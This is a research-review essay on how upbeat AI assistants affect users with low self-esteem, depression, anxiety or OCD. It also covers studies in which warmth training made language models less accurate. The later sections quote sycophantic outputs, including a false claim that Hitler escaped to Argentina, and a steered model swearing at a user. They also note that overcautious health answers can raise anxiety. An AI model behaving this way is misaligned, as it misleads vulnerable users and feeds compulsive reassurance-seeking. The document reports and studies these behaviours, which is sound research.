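Marigold and colleagues put more weight on self-protection. Someone who believes a compliment has more to lose if the other person later changes their mind. The compliment may also raise expectations that the recipient doubts they can meet. In support, they cite experiments that gave people false feedback. After being told they had done well on an intelligence test, people with low self-esteem became more anxious about whether their family, friends and partners accepted them. Being told that they were considerate made them feel less secure in their relationships. This praise came from researchers rather than loved ones, so in some ways it resembles an assistant's praise more than a partner's compliment does.

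*Reactance* is resistance to a message that seems to limit one's freedom, including the freedom to feel as one does. Medical Xpress' *Validation may be best way to support stressed out friends and family* (2020) describes a study of 478 married adults that used reactance to explain why comforting messages fail. "At least you learned something" implies that the listener should stop being upset. Being expected to be happy may add to this pressure.

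The three explanations lead to different predictions about an assistant.

| Explanation | Why praise or reframing fails | Prediction for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Self-verification | It contradicts what the person believes about herself | Praise fails when she can't square it with her self-image, even if she has nothing to lose |
| Self-protection | Believing it would expose her to disappointment or rejection | The problem shrinks, because an assistant can't leave her |
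| Reactance | It pushes her to feel differently | Anyone may resent it, whatever their self-esteem |

Reactance fits the finding that most people prefer validation, but it doesn't by itself explain why people with low self-esteem object more to reframing. One of the other two explanations probably plays a part in that. If self-protection is the main reason, the human studies overstate the danger from a cheerful assistant.

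Even so, assistants may receive a lot of bad news from people with low self-esteem. In *Self-esteem's impacts on intimacy-building*, Forest, Sigler and colleagues review evidence that such people hold back with friends and partners because they fear rejection, but feel safe opening up online. When they do confide in someone, they often express more negativity than other people do, which over time can make human listeners, unlike a program, resentful and less supportive. People with low self-esteem also perceive less support than they receive. In one experiment, after telling their partners about a failure, they saw less support in the response than people with high self-esteem did, although outside observers saw no difference. An assistant's well-judged reply may therefore still seem cold to them.

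### Happy memories and depression

When people are sad, recalling a happy time usually makes them feel better. Joormann, Siemer and Gotlib (2007) tested whether this works in people with depression, and Wisco and Nolen-Hoeksema (2010) summarise the results. When asked, depressed participants recalled happy memories that both they and independent judges rated as positively as those of other participants. But recalling these memories improved their sad mood less than distraction did, while both methods worked for people without depression.

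Isham (2022) adds that depressed people in this research felt no better after recalling a happy memory, and sometimes felt worse. People who had recovered from depression also had trouble using happy memories to lift a sad mood.

Since the memories were equally happy, the problem must come from what people do with them. A depressed person who remembers a holiday with friends may think mainly about how much worse her life has become since. *The Vicissitudes of Positive Autobiographical Recollection as an Emotion Regulation Strategy* tested a similar idea with 39 depressed people and 40 people who had never been depressed. Once they were feeling sad, participants recalled a happy memory that either fitted their current sense of who they were or clashed with it. Depressed participants felt less sad only if the memory fitted, while the others felt better either way.

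The study included only 39 depressed people, divided between two kinds of memory, so it needs repeating. If its finding holds, it affects how an assistant should encourage the student who failed her exam. The assistant could remind her that she passed two harder exams last year, which is true, specific and drawn from her own life. But if she is depressed and no longer feels like the person who passed them, the reminder could make her feel worse.

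Depressed people may also turn away from good feelings. According to Simply Psychology's *Emotion Regulation Strategy Choice In Depression*, depressed participants were more likely than healthy ones to distract themselves from pleasant memories instead of dwelling on them, which reduced their positive feelings. Yael Millgram and colleagues, who ran the research, found this pattern in the laboratory and in daily life, and linked it to a weaker motivation to avoid unpleasant emotions. Distraction does help depressed people when it takes their minds off sadness.

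The evidence on people who have recovered from depression is more mixed than the 2007 study suggests. Simply Psychology's *Positive Autobiographical Memories To Counteract Low Mood In Remitted Depression* describes a 2024 study that followed such people in everyday life and suggests that deliberately recalling happy memories may help them counter a sad mood. Practice may explain the difference, or the memories people choose at home may suit them better than those they recall in a laboratory.

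### Positive treatments for depression

If positivity itself were bad for depressed people, treatments based on positive exercises should do worse than other treatments. In *The Effectiveness of Positive Psychology Interventions for Promoting Well-being*, Lim and Tierney (2022) reviewed randomised trials that compared positive psychology with another active psychological treatment in adults with depression. Ten trials qualified, with 1,341 participants.

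Half of the trials compared positive psychology with cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a standard treatment in which people learn to question unhelpful thoughts and change what they do. In a British trial, 115 people read a chapter a week of a self-help book based on either positive psychology or CBT. An Austrian trial put 92 people in groups that met for two hours a week for 14 weeks, and the positive psychology groups did significantly better than the CBT groups. A Spanish trial with 96 women, also in weekly groups, found no difference between the two treatments.

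| Outcome | Trials | Effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 9 | 0.20 | −0.12 to 0.53 |
| Depression | 10 | 0.15 | −0.19 to 0.49 |

Positive numbers mean that positive psychology did better, but neither result is statistically significant. Lim and Tierney had expected positive psychology to match other treatments on depression and to raise happiness more, since raising happiness is its stated purpose. The results did not clearly support the prediction about happiness.

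The intervals are wide enough to include a moderate advantage or a slight disadvantage for the positive treatment. For happiness, the chance that a random person from the positive treatment ended up happier than a random person from the other treatment could be from about 47% to 65%. Results also varied between trials more than chance would explain, and the funnel plots were lopsided. Lim and Tierney could find a published protocol for only one of the ten trials.

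More than half of the participants came from a single online trial, in which people practised ten positive emotions over three weeks or did ten-minute mindfulness meditations. Both results became significant when Lim and Tierney used a statistical model that gives large trials more weight. This happened only because the online trial then dominated the analysis, so they rightly treated the question as open.

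They also describe an earlier review by Chakhssi and colleagues, which pooled 30 studies of people with psychiatric or physical illnesses. Positive psychology interventions produced small improvements in wellbeing and depression. Without the low-quality studies, the effect on depression was no longer significant. Sin and Lyubomirsky had found that depressed people benefited more than others, but this may be because people who aren't depressed have few symptoms to reduce.

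These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that depressed people can't tolerate positivity, though they don't show that positive psychology is better than standard treatment. A randomised trial published in 2019 by Michelle Craske and colleagues gives further reason to doubt that idea. They developed a positive therapy for people with depression or anxiety who feel little pleasure, and compared it with a therapy aimed at negative emotions. In the positive therapy, people planned enjoyable activities, relived them in detail, looked for silver linings, and practised gratitude and generosity. Six months after treatment, they reported more positive emotion and fewer symptoms than the other group.

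Looking for silver linings is positive reframing, which people with low self-esteem resisted in the 2014 studies. But in Craske's therapy, patients find the silver linings themselves, over many sessions, with a therapist who knows what they are going through, whereas an assistant may supply one in its first sentence.

Good events can also improve depressed people's mood in everyday life. Bylsma and colleagues (2011) asked people about their feelings and recent events over several days, and found that depressed people's negative feelings fell more after good events than other people's did. Researchers call this pattern mood brightening. Part of the reason may be that depressed people start out feeling worse and so have more room to improve.

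A cheerful sentence is a minor event. Finishing a housing application that she has put off for a month might be a more significant one for a depressed user, even if the assistant that helped her replied plainly. For many users, competent help may improve mood more than a cheerful tone does, although none of these studies tested that.

### When encouragement is more likely to help

The failures and successes above differ in a few ways that an assistant's designers can control, including whether the person can believe what she reads. National Geographic's *The peril of positive thinking* reports Joanne Wood's advice to use specific statements that are difficult to dispute. "I choose good gifts for people" is safer than "I'm a generous person". In the memory study, likewise, depressed people benefited only from memories that fitted their sense of themselves.

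Research on compliments partly supports giving specific praise. Ashokkumar and Swann describe experiments in which people with low self-esteem enjoyed a compliment as much as anyone if they thought of it as a remark about one piece of behaviour. When they thought about what it meant for their character, it clashed with their self-image.

*More Than Words* seems at first to have found the reverse. Fifty-three students recalled a compliment from a romantic partner. Half described the partner's exact words, where they were and what they were wearing. The other half explained why the partner admired them and what this meant for the relationship. Explaining the compliment helped students with low self-esteem more than describing it, and they felt as positive about it as students with high self-esteem did. The effect was still there two weeks later among the 29 students whose answers the researchers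 could use.

This result should be treated with some caution. The researchers started with 70 students and removed the 17 who identified as Asian after finding that they had lower self-esteem scores. The researchers reasonably suspected that these students interpreted the questionnaire differently, but they also report that the results were weaker with everyone included.

The two findings may also be compatible. When you explain *why* a partner admires you, you assume the admiration is real and look for reasons you find convincing, whereas being asked if you really are a considerate person can lead you to argue with yourself. This is a reason for an assistant to say "Your second paragraph explains the problem clearly" rather than "You're a brilliant writer", and perhaps also to ask the user what she did to make the paragraph work. Ashokkumar and Swann describe related experiments in which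 people wrote about why they had succeeded at something. Those with negative self-views then rated their ability higher and kept going longer after a later failure.

Whether the person wants a positive view and helps produce it also seems to matter. Caceros and colleagues cite evidence that people who look for something good in their own experiences of racism tend to feel better, even though their participants disliked hearing it from a friend. In *One size does not fit all*, the people who benefited most from reframing were those who had offered it to someone else, presumably because they believed in it. Forest and colleagues suggest asking people which kind of support they would like. An assistant can do this more easily than most friends, since the question doesn't seem odd coming from a program.

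It is plausible that acknowledging a person's feelings before encouraging her helps, but the evidence is less direct. Ashokkumar and Swann propose confirming part of a person's negative view while drawing attention to her strengths, so that she doesn't feel misunderstood. But most of the experiments compare validation with reframing instead of combining them. They don't show whether a reply that does both works better than one that only validates, or whether the order matters.

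Their proposal also needs care with depressed users. If someone writes "I'm useless and everyone would be better off without me", confirming her view of herself would be dangerous. An assistant can acknowledge her pain and take it seriously without agreeing that she is useless or telling her that she's amazing.

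## Anxious users and the pressure to feel good

Anxiety is mostly about things that haven't happened yet, so a cheerful reply to an anxious person usually contains a prediction, such as "It'll be fine!" This can be unhelpful even to someone with high self-esteem. She may be using her fear to prepare, bracing for bad news, or asking for the tenth time that evening whether she is safe.

Nobody seems to have randomly assigned anxious people to a cheerful or a plain assistant, so everything below about an assistant's tone is inferred, mostly from studies of students taking tests, people watching sad films and patients describing their compulsions. The case against repeated reassurance is fairly strong, but the evidence that encouragement worsens anxious people's performance is weaker than commonly thought. Practising positive thoughts seems to help anxious people on average.

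### Preparing by imagining failure

*Defensive pessimism* is a strategy in which people set low expectations and then imagine in detail what could go wrong. Norem (2008), in *Defensive Pessimism, Anxiety, and the Complexity of Evaluating Self-Regulation*, gives the example of Sarah, who is nervous about a business trip. She imagines heavy traffic on the way to the airport and the airline losing the suitcase with her suit and presentation. So she leaves early and packs a spare suit and a second copy of the presentation in her hand luggage. Her gloomy thoughts are about the future and concrete enough to act on, unlike rumination, which goes over the past.

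In *Defensive pessimism* (1986), Norem and Cantor interfered with this strategy by telling some participants that they were expected to do well. Defensive pessimists who were told this performed worse than those who weren't, but the encouragement didn't hurt the optimists' performance. In a 1996 experiment, people imagined mistakes, a perfect performance or a relaxing scene before throwing darts, and defensive pessimists scored highest after imagining mistakes. Norem also describes two studies in which defensive pessimists did worse after researchers improved their mood. In one of them, the pessimists also thought ahead less.

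In *The effects of negative reflection for defensive pessimists*, Seery, West and colleagues (2008) screened 677 students and chose 27 who used defensive pessimism and 31 who didn't. Before a three-minute word test, each student wrote about four short scenes. Some students' scenes had the test going badly, some had it going well, and others were about something relaxing, such as settling down with a favourite book. For each test item, students had to find a word that goes with three others, such as "ball" for "base", "snow" and "dance".

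Defensive pessimists who had imagined failure got a higher share of their attempted answers right than those who had imagined something relaxing (d = 1.04). In the failure group, 17% gave any wrong answers, compared with 80% in the relaxation group. The failure group's heart and blood-flow measurements during the test also showed the strongest signs of threat. Imagining failure apparently made them more careful without calming them.

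This is weaker evidence against cheerfulness than it sounds. Each condition had only about nine defensive pessimists, so the 95% confidence interval for that d runs from roughly 0 to 2. The total number of correct answers showed no reliable pattern. The defensive pessimists who had imagined the test going well didn't differ significantly from either of the other groups, so the experiment doesn't show that positive thinking hurt them.

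At least one attempt to repeat the finding about encouragement has failed. In an undergraduate thesis, *The Effect of Encouragement on Defensive Pessimism as an Anxiety Amplifier*, Parra (2009) gave people three sets of 15 anagrams and encouraged a random half of the groups she compared. Encouragement didn't disrupt the defensive pessimists' performance. Parra also found signs that the standard questionnaire doesn't identify defensive pessimists very well. This could explain the failure, but it is also a problem for the earlier studies.

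By definition, defensive pessimists usually succeed. Seery and colleagues excluded students with a poor academic record, whose low expectations might simply be accurate. The student who has just failed her exam again may therefore not be a defensive pessimist. A better example is a user with excellent reviews at work who writes, the night before a talk, that everything is going to go wrong. If the early experiments are right, replying "You'll be amazing, stop worrying!" might discourage the thoughts that would make her test the projector. Asking "What will you do if the projector fails?" would fit her strategy.

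Norem writes that defensive pessimists usually perform about as well as optimists but report more stress and negative emotion. She argues that it would be fairer to compare them with equally anxious people who don't use the strategy. *Understanding the role of stress, personality and coping on learning motivation*, a student survey from the pandemic, found that anxious defensive pessimists were as motivated to learn as optimists, but it counted only those who were highly satisfied with their course. An assistant shouldn't teach everyone to expect the worst.

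### Worrying to soften the blow

People with *generalised anxiety disorder* worry excessively about many parts of their lives and find it hard to stop. The *contrast avoidance model*, which Newman and Llera proposed in 2011, offers a reason why some of them don't welcome things that lift their mood. According to the model, people with the disorder particularly dread a sudden drop from feeling fine to feeling terrible, so they worry in order to feel bad already when bad news comes. A questionnaire based on the model, which Zhang, Llera and colleagues translated into Chinese in *Validation of the Chinese version of the Contrast Avoidance Questionnaires* (2026), includes the item "I worry to prevent my emotions from dropping suddenly."

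Suppose bad news would leave someone at 70 on a distress scale from 0 to 100. If she was relaxed beforehand, at 20, her distress rises by 50 points. If she had already worried herself up to 60, it rises by only 10. She ends up equally upset either way, but worrying makes her miserable for the afternoon before the news while sparing her the sudden 50-point rise.

Llera and Newman found this pattern in *Rethinking the role of worry in generalized anxiety disorder* (2014). They randomly assigned 48 people with the disorder and 47 people without anxiety to worry, relax or do something neutral, and then showed them frightening, sad and funny film clips. Worrying raised people's negative emotions, which stayed raised during the upsetting clips. People who had relaxed or done something neutral felt much better before the upsetting clips and much worse during them. Those with the disorder said worrying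 had helped them cope with the clips more than the other activities did, while those without anxiety said it had helped less.

Two diary studies looked for the same thing in everyday life. In *The Effects of Worry in Daily Life*, 31 people with the disorder and 37 without answered questions ten times a day for eight days. After people had worried more, they were less likely to have their thoughts turn sharply more negative an hour later, but they stayed more keyed up.

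The other study is more relevant to cheerfulness because it included pleasant moments. Vîslă, Zinbarg and colleagues (2021), in *Worry and Positive Episodes in the Daily Lives of Individuals*, asked 49 people with the disorder to record their worries and good experiences for a week. Anxiety rose more when a worry followed a good experience than when it followed another worry. This fits the model, but it would be expected anyway, because people were less anxious during good experiences and so had further to rise. The good experiences didn't make the next worry any more intense. People also felt more in control during good experiences than while worrying, which is some evidence against the idea that feeling good makes chronic worriers feel exposed.

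Another reason for caution about the model is its claim that worry keeps the body in a state of high arousal. *Heterogeneity in Autonomic Arousal Level in Perseverative Worry* points to many studies in which worriers' arousal was not raised.

If the model is right, an assistant that tells a chronic worrier "Relax, it'll be fine!" is asking her to give up her protection before she knows the outcome. She should still welcome good news. Zhang and colleagues describe discomfort with lasting positive states, not passing ones, and part of their questionnaire is about enjoying a good outcome more after having worried. An assistant could therefore congratulate her when her test results come back clear, but constantly trying to keep her spirits up while she waits would be more of a problem.

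### When reassurance keeps the fear going

People with *obsessive-compulsive disorder* (OCD) have distressing, unwanted thoughts (obsessions) and do things (compulsions) to relieve the distress. A compulsion can be a physical act, such as washing or checking, or a question, such as "Are you sure I locked the door?" People with *health anxiety*, a persistent fear of being seriously ill, ask similar questions about lumps and heartbeats.

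The answer "Yes, you locked it" may be true and bring immediate relief. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, explain why it can still do harm. In exposure and response prevention, the best-supported psychological treatment for OCD, a patient might leave home, doubt that she locked the door, and neither check nor ask. When the disaster she expects doesn't happen, she learns that the danger was smaller than she thought and that she can stand not knowing. An immediate answer would end the doubt before she could learn either. The relief would also reward her for asking, making her more likely to ask next time. When relatives regularly answer such questions, patients' symptoms often get worse and treatment often works less well.

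Relatives eventually get tired of giving reassurance or refuse to. A chatbot will usually answer immediately, at any hour, and a user can keep rewording the question until the answer fits her exact fear. Zaboski and colleagues suspect this makes chatbots an unusually powerful source of reassurance, but they say no study has tested whether reassurance from AI interferes with what patients learn.

Researchers do have good evidence that people use chatbots this way. *Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026) analysed 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum on OCD. In 31 of them, people described compulsions involving AI, such as asking for reassurance, confessing or getting it to make their decisions. One person now took their questions to ChatGPT instead of to friends, so the friends thought the person was getting better. Another said reassurance from AI always helped to end a spiral. People who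 are struggling are probably more likely to post, so the numbers don't show how common the problem is.

For *Interactions of Technology and Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Symptomatology in Adults*, Occhino-Moede, Sulivan-Pascual and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 adults who said they had OCD. The participants used search engines, social media and language models for compulsive checking. Some found that the urge to check subsided once they reached a source they trusted, while others were never satisfied. Patients seeking psychotherapy at a German hospital also reported repeatedly asking chatbots whether a symptom could mean a severe illness, according to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*.

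The most detailed record is in *Can I Trust My Body?* (Pan, Hui and Prpa, 2026), which examines three years of Pan's conversations with ChatGPT. Pan has panic disorder, and the conversations cover 43 episodes of panic-like symptoms. Of the 636 replies with a clear main purpose, 114 mainly reassured him and 97 mainly tried to stop him from checking. In one conversation, he reported a raised blood pressure reading and asked if he was safe. After ChatGPT reassured him, he measured again and reported the new reading. After a third reading, ChatGPT told him to stop checking, and he then admitted taking more than 30 measurements in half an hour. The record doesn't show if he stopped. Pan classified all the replies himself, and one person's experience may not be typical, but the conversation shows how a sensible first answer can begin a ritual of checking and seeking reassurance.

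Reassurance doesn't have to be cheerful, and none of these studies compared tones. If Zaboski and colleagues are right, the speed, certainty and endless repetition of the answers cause the harm, so a flat "The door is locked" repeated thirty times would do as much harm as an enthusiastic one. A cheerful tone probably makes things worse mainly by adding certainty, since "You're totally fine!" leaves less room for doubt than "That's unlikely to be serious."

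A gloomier assistant wouldn't be safer. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) argues that overcautious health answers can needlessly increase anxiety. It cites a 2016 study in which people with high health anxiety felt more anxious after checking symptoms online, while those with low health anxiety felt relieved.

It is still unclear whether chatbots raise or lower health anxiety overall. In *Generative AI use before medical visits*, a Polish survey, people who trusted AI more reported smaller increases in anxiety (a fairly strong correlation of −0.54). Trust may have made the answers more soothing, or frightening answers may have made people trust AI less. Even if the answers did soothe people, the relief could be the short-term kind that keeps a compulsion going.

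### Feeling obliged to be happy

An assistant's cheerfulness could also make people feel that they ought to be cheerful themselves. Some of the research on this enforced optimism is experimental.

Mauss, Tamir and colleagues (2011) argued in *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Happy?* that people who value happiness highly set themselves up for disappointment, especially when things are going well and they have no excuse for not being happy. In an experiment, women who had been led to value happiness more reacted less positively than a control group to a situation designed to make them happy, apparently because they were disappointed with their own feelings. Valuing happiness more didn't change their reactions to a situation designed to make them sad.

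Experiments on social pressure have had similar results. McGuirk and colleagues (2018) found that people who failed at a task dwelt on it more if their surroundings had emphasised the importance of happiness. *Perceiving societal pressure to be happy is linked to poor well-being* (Dejonckheere, Rhee and colleagues, 2022) also cites an experiment in which mock articles about the social downsides of negative emotions made people's negative emotions stronger and longer-lasting. These results suggest that a persistently upbeat assistant could make the student brood more about her failed exam. But "You've got this!" at most implies how people should feel, whereas an article praising happiness states it explicitly.

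The rest of the evidence is correlational. In the other study by Mauss and colleagues, women who valued happiness more tended to report less of it. In later work, Mauss, Zerwas, Ford and John distinguished between aspiring to be happy and being concerned about whether one is happy enough. Only the concern was associated with worse wellbeing, so wanting to be happy seems harmless if people don't keep judging whether they are happy enough. An assistant that keeps asking "Feeling better yet?" might encourage them to judge.

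Dejonckheere and colleagues surveyed 7,443 people in 40 countries, mostly psychology students. They measured two kinds of perceived pressure from society, and correlated each with people's wellbeing:

| Outcome | Pressure to be happy | Pressure not to feel depressed or anxious |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | −0.05 | −0.21 |
| Frequency of positive emotions | −0.10 | −0.23 |
| Frequency of negative emotions | 0.27 | 0.31 |
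| Symptoms of depression | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Symptoms of anxiety | 0.22 | 0.23 |

These are averages within countries. A correlation of 0.21 is modest and means that pressure to be happy accounts for about 4% of the differences between people in depressive symptoms. But the link with depression was statistically significant in 32 of the 40 countries and didn't reverse in any. The link with life satisfaction was much less consistent and reversed in five countries.

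Both kinds of pressure were more strongly associated with worse wellbeing in countries where people rate their lives highly, though people there didn't report more pressure on average. Dejonckheere and colleagues suggest that falling short of a standard may hurt more when everyone else seems to meet it. Users may not compare themselves with a cheerful assistant as they would with a happy neighbour.

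A survey taken at one time can't show whether pressure makes people depressed or whether depressed people notice more pressure. In an earlier study that followed people in daily life, depressive symptoms tended to increase after people felt more pressure not to feel negative. That order fits a causal effect, but something else, such as an argument with a partner, could have caused both.

In the table, pressure not to feel bad is more strongly associated with every outcome than pressure to feel good, and the difference is large for life satisfaction. If this carries over to assistants, "Don't be sad!" is riskier than "What lovely news!", although both would count as upbeat.

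### Anxious people can benefit from positive thoughts

Carr et al. found that positive psychology programmes reduce anxiety on average. A brief exercise in savouring good experiences may do more for anxious people. In *Savouring as an Intervention to Decrease Negative Affect in Anxious Mothers*, mothers with more general anxiety had a larger drop in negative feelings after the exercise. However, this result came from an exploratory analysis, and the exercise didn't increase positive feelings.

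*The power of positive thinking* (Eagleson, Hayes and colleagues, 2016) tested something closer to optimism training in people with generalised anxiety disorder. Participants learned to replace their worries with positive thoughts, practised for a week, and filled in questionnaires again a month later. One group pictured their worries turning out well, one described the good outcomes in words, and one pictured pleasant things unrelated to their worries. Worry and anxiety fell substantially in all three groups, and participants became more optimistic.

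The study had no untreated group, so Eagleson and colleagues compared the improvement with that of untreated patients in other trials. Worry fell by 1.92 standard deviations in their study and by an average of 0.03 in the untreated groups. The gap is too large to dismiss easily, but expectation and attention could explain some of it. The analysis also left out 26 of the 128 people who qualified, including 12 who said that for most of a check they couldn't think as instructed. People who find positive thinking impossible may be the ones an upbeat assistant would bother.

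These results are hard to reconcile with the contrast avoidance model's claim that chronic worriers are uncomfortable when they feel good for long. They don't contradict the research on defensive pessimism, which measured performance. Encouragement could make someone calmer before a talk but less prepared for it.

Like the patients who looked for silver linings in Craske's therapy, Eagleson's participants came up with their own good outcomes. If a user is worrying about how to pay a bill, an assistant that asks "What would a good outcome look like?" is closer to what helped in that study than one that says "I'm sure it'll all work out!"

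## Checking the facts: how a warm or cheerful tone changes a model's answers

Changing an assistant's tone can change the facts it gives users. In the main experiment on this, researchers trained five language models to sound warmer, and the models then got about 7 more questions wrong per 100. Some of that increase may come from the training process itself, and the models are now old. There is hardly any evidence on cheerfulness alone. Still, testing an assistant before and after a change of tone takes little effort, and the possible loss of accuracy is large enough to justify it.

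### Five models trained to sound warm

Ibrahim and colleagues started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite each of the 3,667 replies in the style of a close, supportive friend, with instructions to keep every fact. They then fine-tuned Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies. ("8B" means that a model has 8 billion parameters, the adjustable values inside it.) The fine-tuned models scored higher for warmth on an automated measure, and human raters also found them warmer.

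The original and warm versions then answered the same four sets of questions: trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and medical exam questions reworded as if the user were asking about a relative. The warm versions' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. Allowing for differences between models and tests, the average rise was 7.4 points. The original models usually answered correctly, so this was a large relative increase, about 60% on average.

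*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes some of the warm models' answers. Asked which war had the most casualties without US participation, the warm GPT-4o named World War II, then added that the US had played a significant role in it. Asked about Hitler's death, the warm Mistral-Small invited the user to "dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and wrote that declassified documents supported the claim that he escaped to Argentina.

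The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. When the user expressed sadness, as in "I'm feeling down about everything lately", the gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no clear difference. When the user expressed admiration for the model, the gap narrowed to 5.2 points.

In another version, the user suggested a wrong answer. The warm models' error rate was then 11 points higher than the originals', which Ibrahim and colleagues present as evidence of sycophancy. But in the same analysis, the gap was already 7.6 points when the user suggested nothing. Warmth therefore added about 3.4 points of sycophancy, and the rest of the gap is ordinary inaccuracy.

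### Where "10 to 30 points" comes from

According to the paper's abstract, warm models had error rates 10 to 30 points higher, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 7.4. The earlier version gives separate results for each model, averaged over the four tests. The table shows how many points accuracy fell after warmth training, with averages across the models in the last row.

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
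|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Average | 6.8 | 11.3 | 8.6 | 14.7 |

Only half of the 20 individual results reach 10 points, and only one comes close to 30. The abstract's range describes the worse combinations of model and user, though results on single tests may have been higher. About 7 points is a fairer summary for a plain question. The table's 6.8 is a simple average, and the 7.4 comes from a statistical model. The 11 points for false beliefs also include questions with added emotions and other personal remarks, so the table's figure for a false belief alone is lower, at 8.6.

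GPT-4o was by far the most accurate of the five models, and users' sadness didn't widen its gap. Stronger models may be less affected by a user's mood. But GPT-4o's error rate on plain questions rose by half, from about 8% to 12%.

### Whether warmth is to blame

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever style it teaches, so Ibrahim and colleagues also gave the models a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge and a set of school maths problems. The warm versions did about as well as the originals on both, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. The main tests called for written answers, which leave more room for vagueness and agreement than multiple-choice answers do.

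The shorter length of warm replies explains little of warmth's effect on accuracy. Warm replies averaged 734 characters and original ones 877, and longer replies tended to be slightly more accurate, but adjusting for length only lowered the effect of warmth from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

The strongest check was to train three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a "cold" style: concise, direct and emotionally neutral. Their error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' to 13 below, depending on the model and the kind of question. With sad users, accuracy fell by 0.6 points for the cold Qwen-32B and by 20.8 points for the warm one.

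Cold training isn't a neutral comparison, though. It made Llama-70B about 7 points more accurate on plain questions, so a concise, direct style may improve accuracy by itself. The gap between warm and cold models could arise both because warmth lowers accuracy and because directness raises it.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added the missing comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three small models on a larger collection of the same kind of conversations, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites. The table averages their results over the three models.

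| Test | Change in accuracy, original replies | Change in accuracy, warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | −7.0 points | −6.7 points |
| Common misconceptions | −7.0 points | −5.7 points |
| Medical questions | −5.0 points | −5.3 points |

Training without any change of tone did about as much harm as training for warmth. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues conclude that the harm comes mainly from a mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions.

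This is a serious challenge to the 7.4-point figure, but it doesn't rule out some harm from warmth. All three models had around 8 billion parameters, and small models may be easier to damage. The researchers used almost ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues, and their misconception and medical tests were multiple-choice. Mismatched conversations should also have harmed the larger models that received cold training, but they mostly didn't.

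Another of their own experiments suggests that training a model to be warm throughout can make it more likely to contradict its stated beliefs under pressure. They built two versions of training data that resembled the tests. One was warm throughout. In the other, the tone depended on the task: direct for maths, firm where users were likely to be wrong, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. The models trained to be warm throughout kept nearly all their factual accuracy, but their scores on the test of contradicting stated beliefs fell by 23, 9 and 13 points. With the varied tone, two models' scores fell by 8 and 6 points and the third's rose by 20. That test had only 125 questions, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

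These studies suggest that some of the original 7.4 points came from fine-tuning itself, particularly in the smallest model. Warmth probably accounts for some of the rest, since warm training made models much worse with sad users and cold training on the same conversations did not. Nobody seems to have tested a large model with sad users after fine-tuning it on replies left in their original tone, which would settle much of the argument.

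#### Asking for warmth instead of training it

A company can also change an assistant's tone with written instructions. When Ibrahim and colleagues did this, the drop in accuracy was smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning. In the earlier version of their paper, Llama-70B's accuracy on the plain questions rose by 4.4 percentage points. Qwen-32B's fell by 4.1 points, and by 9.3 points when the user had suggested a wrong answer.

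Shi, Mehreen and colleagues found similarly uneven results. Telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply cut its accuracy on trivia from 73% to 62%. Telling it to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts produced its best trivia score. The always-warm instructions improved a small Llama model's maths but halved its score on a test of medical reasoning.

*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports an even wider range of effects among 13 small open models told to play more or less agreeable characters. Agreeable characters greatly increased sycophancy in some models and barely increased it in others. Because the effect varies so much, a company has to measure how a friendly instruction changes its own model.

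### Happiness, sycophancy and harshness inside one model

All five models in the warmth experiment date from 2024. A somewhat newer study by Anthropic of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing cheerfulness. The researchers looked for patterns in the model's internal activations corresponding to particular emotions, then used them as steering vectors to change its behavior.

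They found the patterns in four steps:

1. They listed 171 emotion words, including "happy", "loving", "calm" and "desperate".
2. For each word, they had the model write 1,200 very short stories about a character who feels that emotion, without using the word or a close synonym.
3. They recorded the model's activations on the stories, averaged them for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. What remained for "happy" was whatever distinguished the happy stories from the rest.
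4. They removed patterns that also varied in emotionally neutral text.

The resulting emotion vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one check, a user reported taking a painkiller, and the researchers varied only the number of milligrams, from safe to dangerous amounts. The vectors' activity changed with the dose.

The researchers then added or subtracted individual vectors while the model answered people with very unlikely beliefs. Adding the happy, loving or calm vector made the model more sycophantic. Subtracting any of the three made it less sycophantic but harsher, meaning it criticised people unnecessarily.

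One user wrote that their paintings predicted disasters and that they were now afraid to paint. Without steering, the model politely explained coincidence and selective memory, suggested a dated and witnessed test, and acknowledged that the fear was real. With the loving vector added, it replied, "Instead of fearing your gift, perhaps paint with intention." With the loving vector subtracted, it rejected the belief more bluntly than it had without steering. With the calm vector subtracted, it swore at the user, declared a mental breakdown and demanded that they see a psychiatrist immediately.

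Turning down happiness or affection made this model harsher, and the best answer to the painter came from leaving the setting alone. This result points to a trade-off between sycophancy and harshness, so reducing warmth may not be the right fix for an assistant that has become too agreeable.

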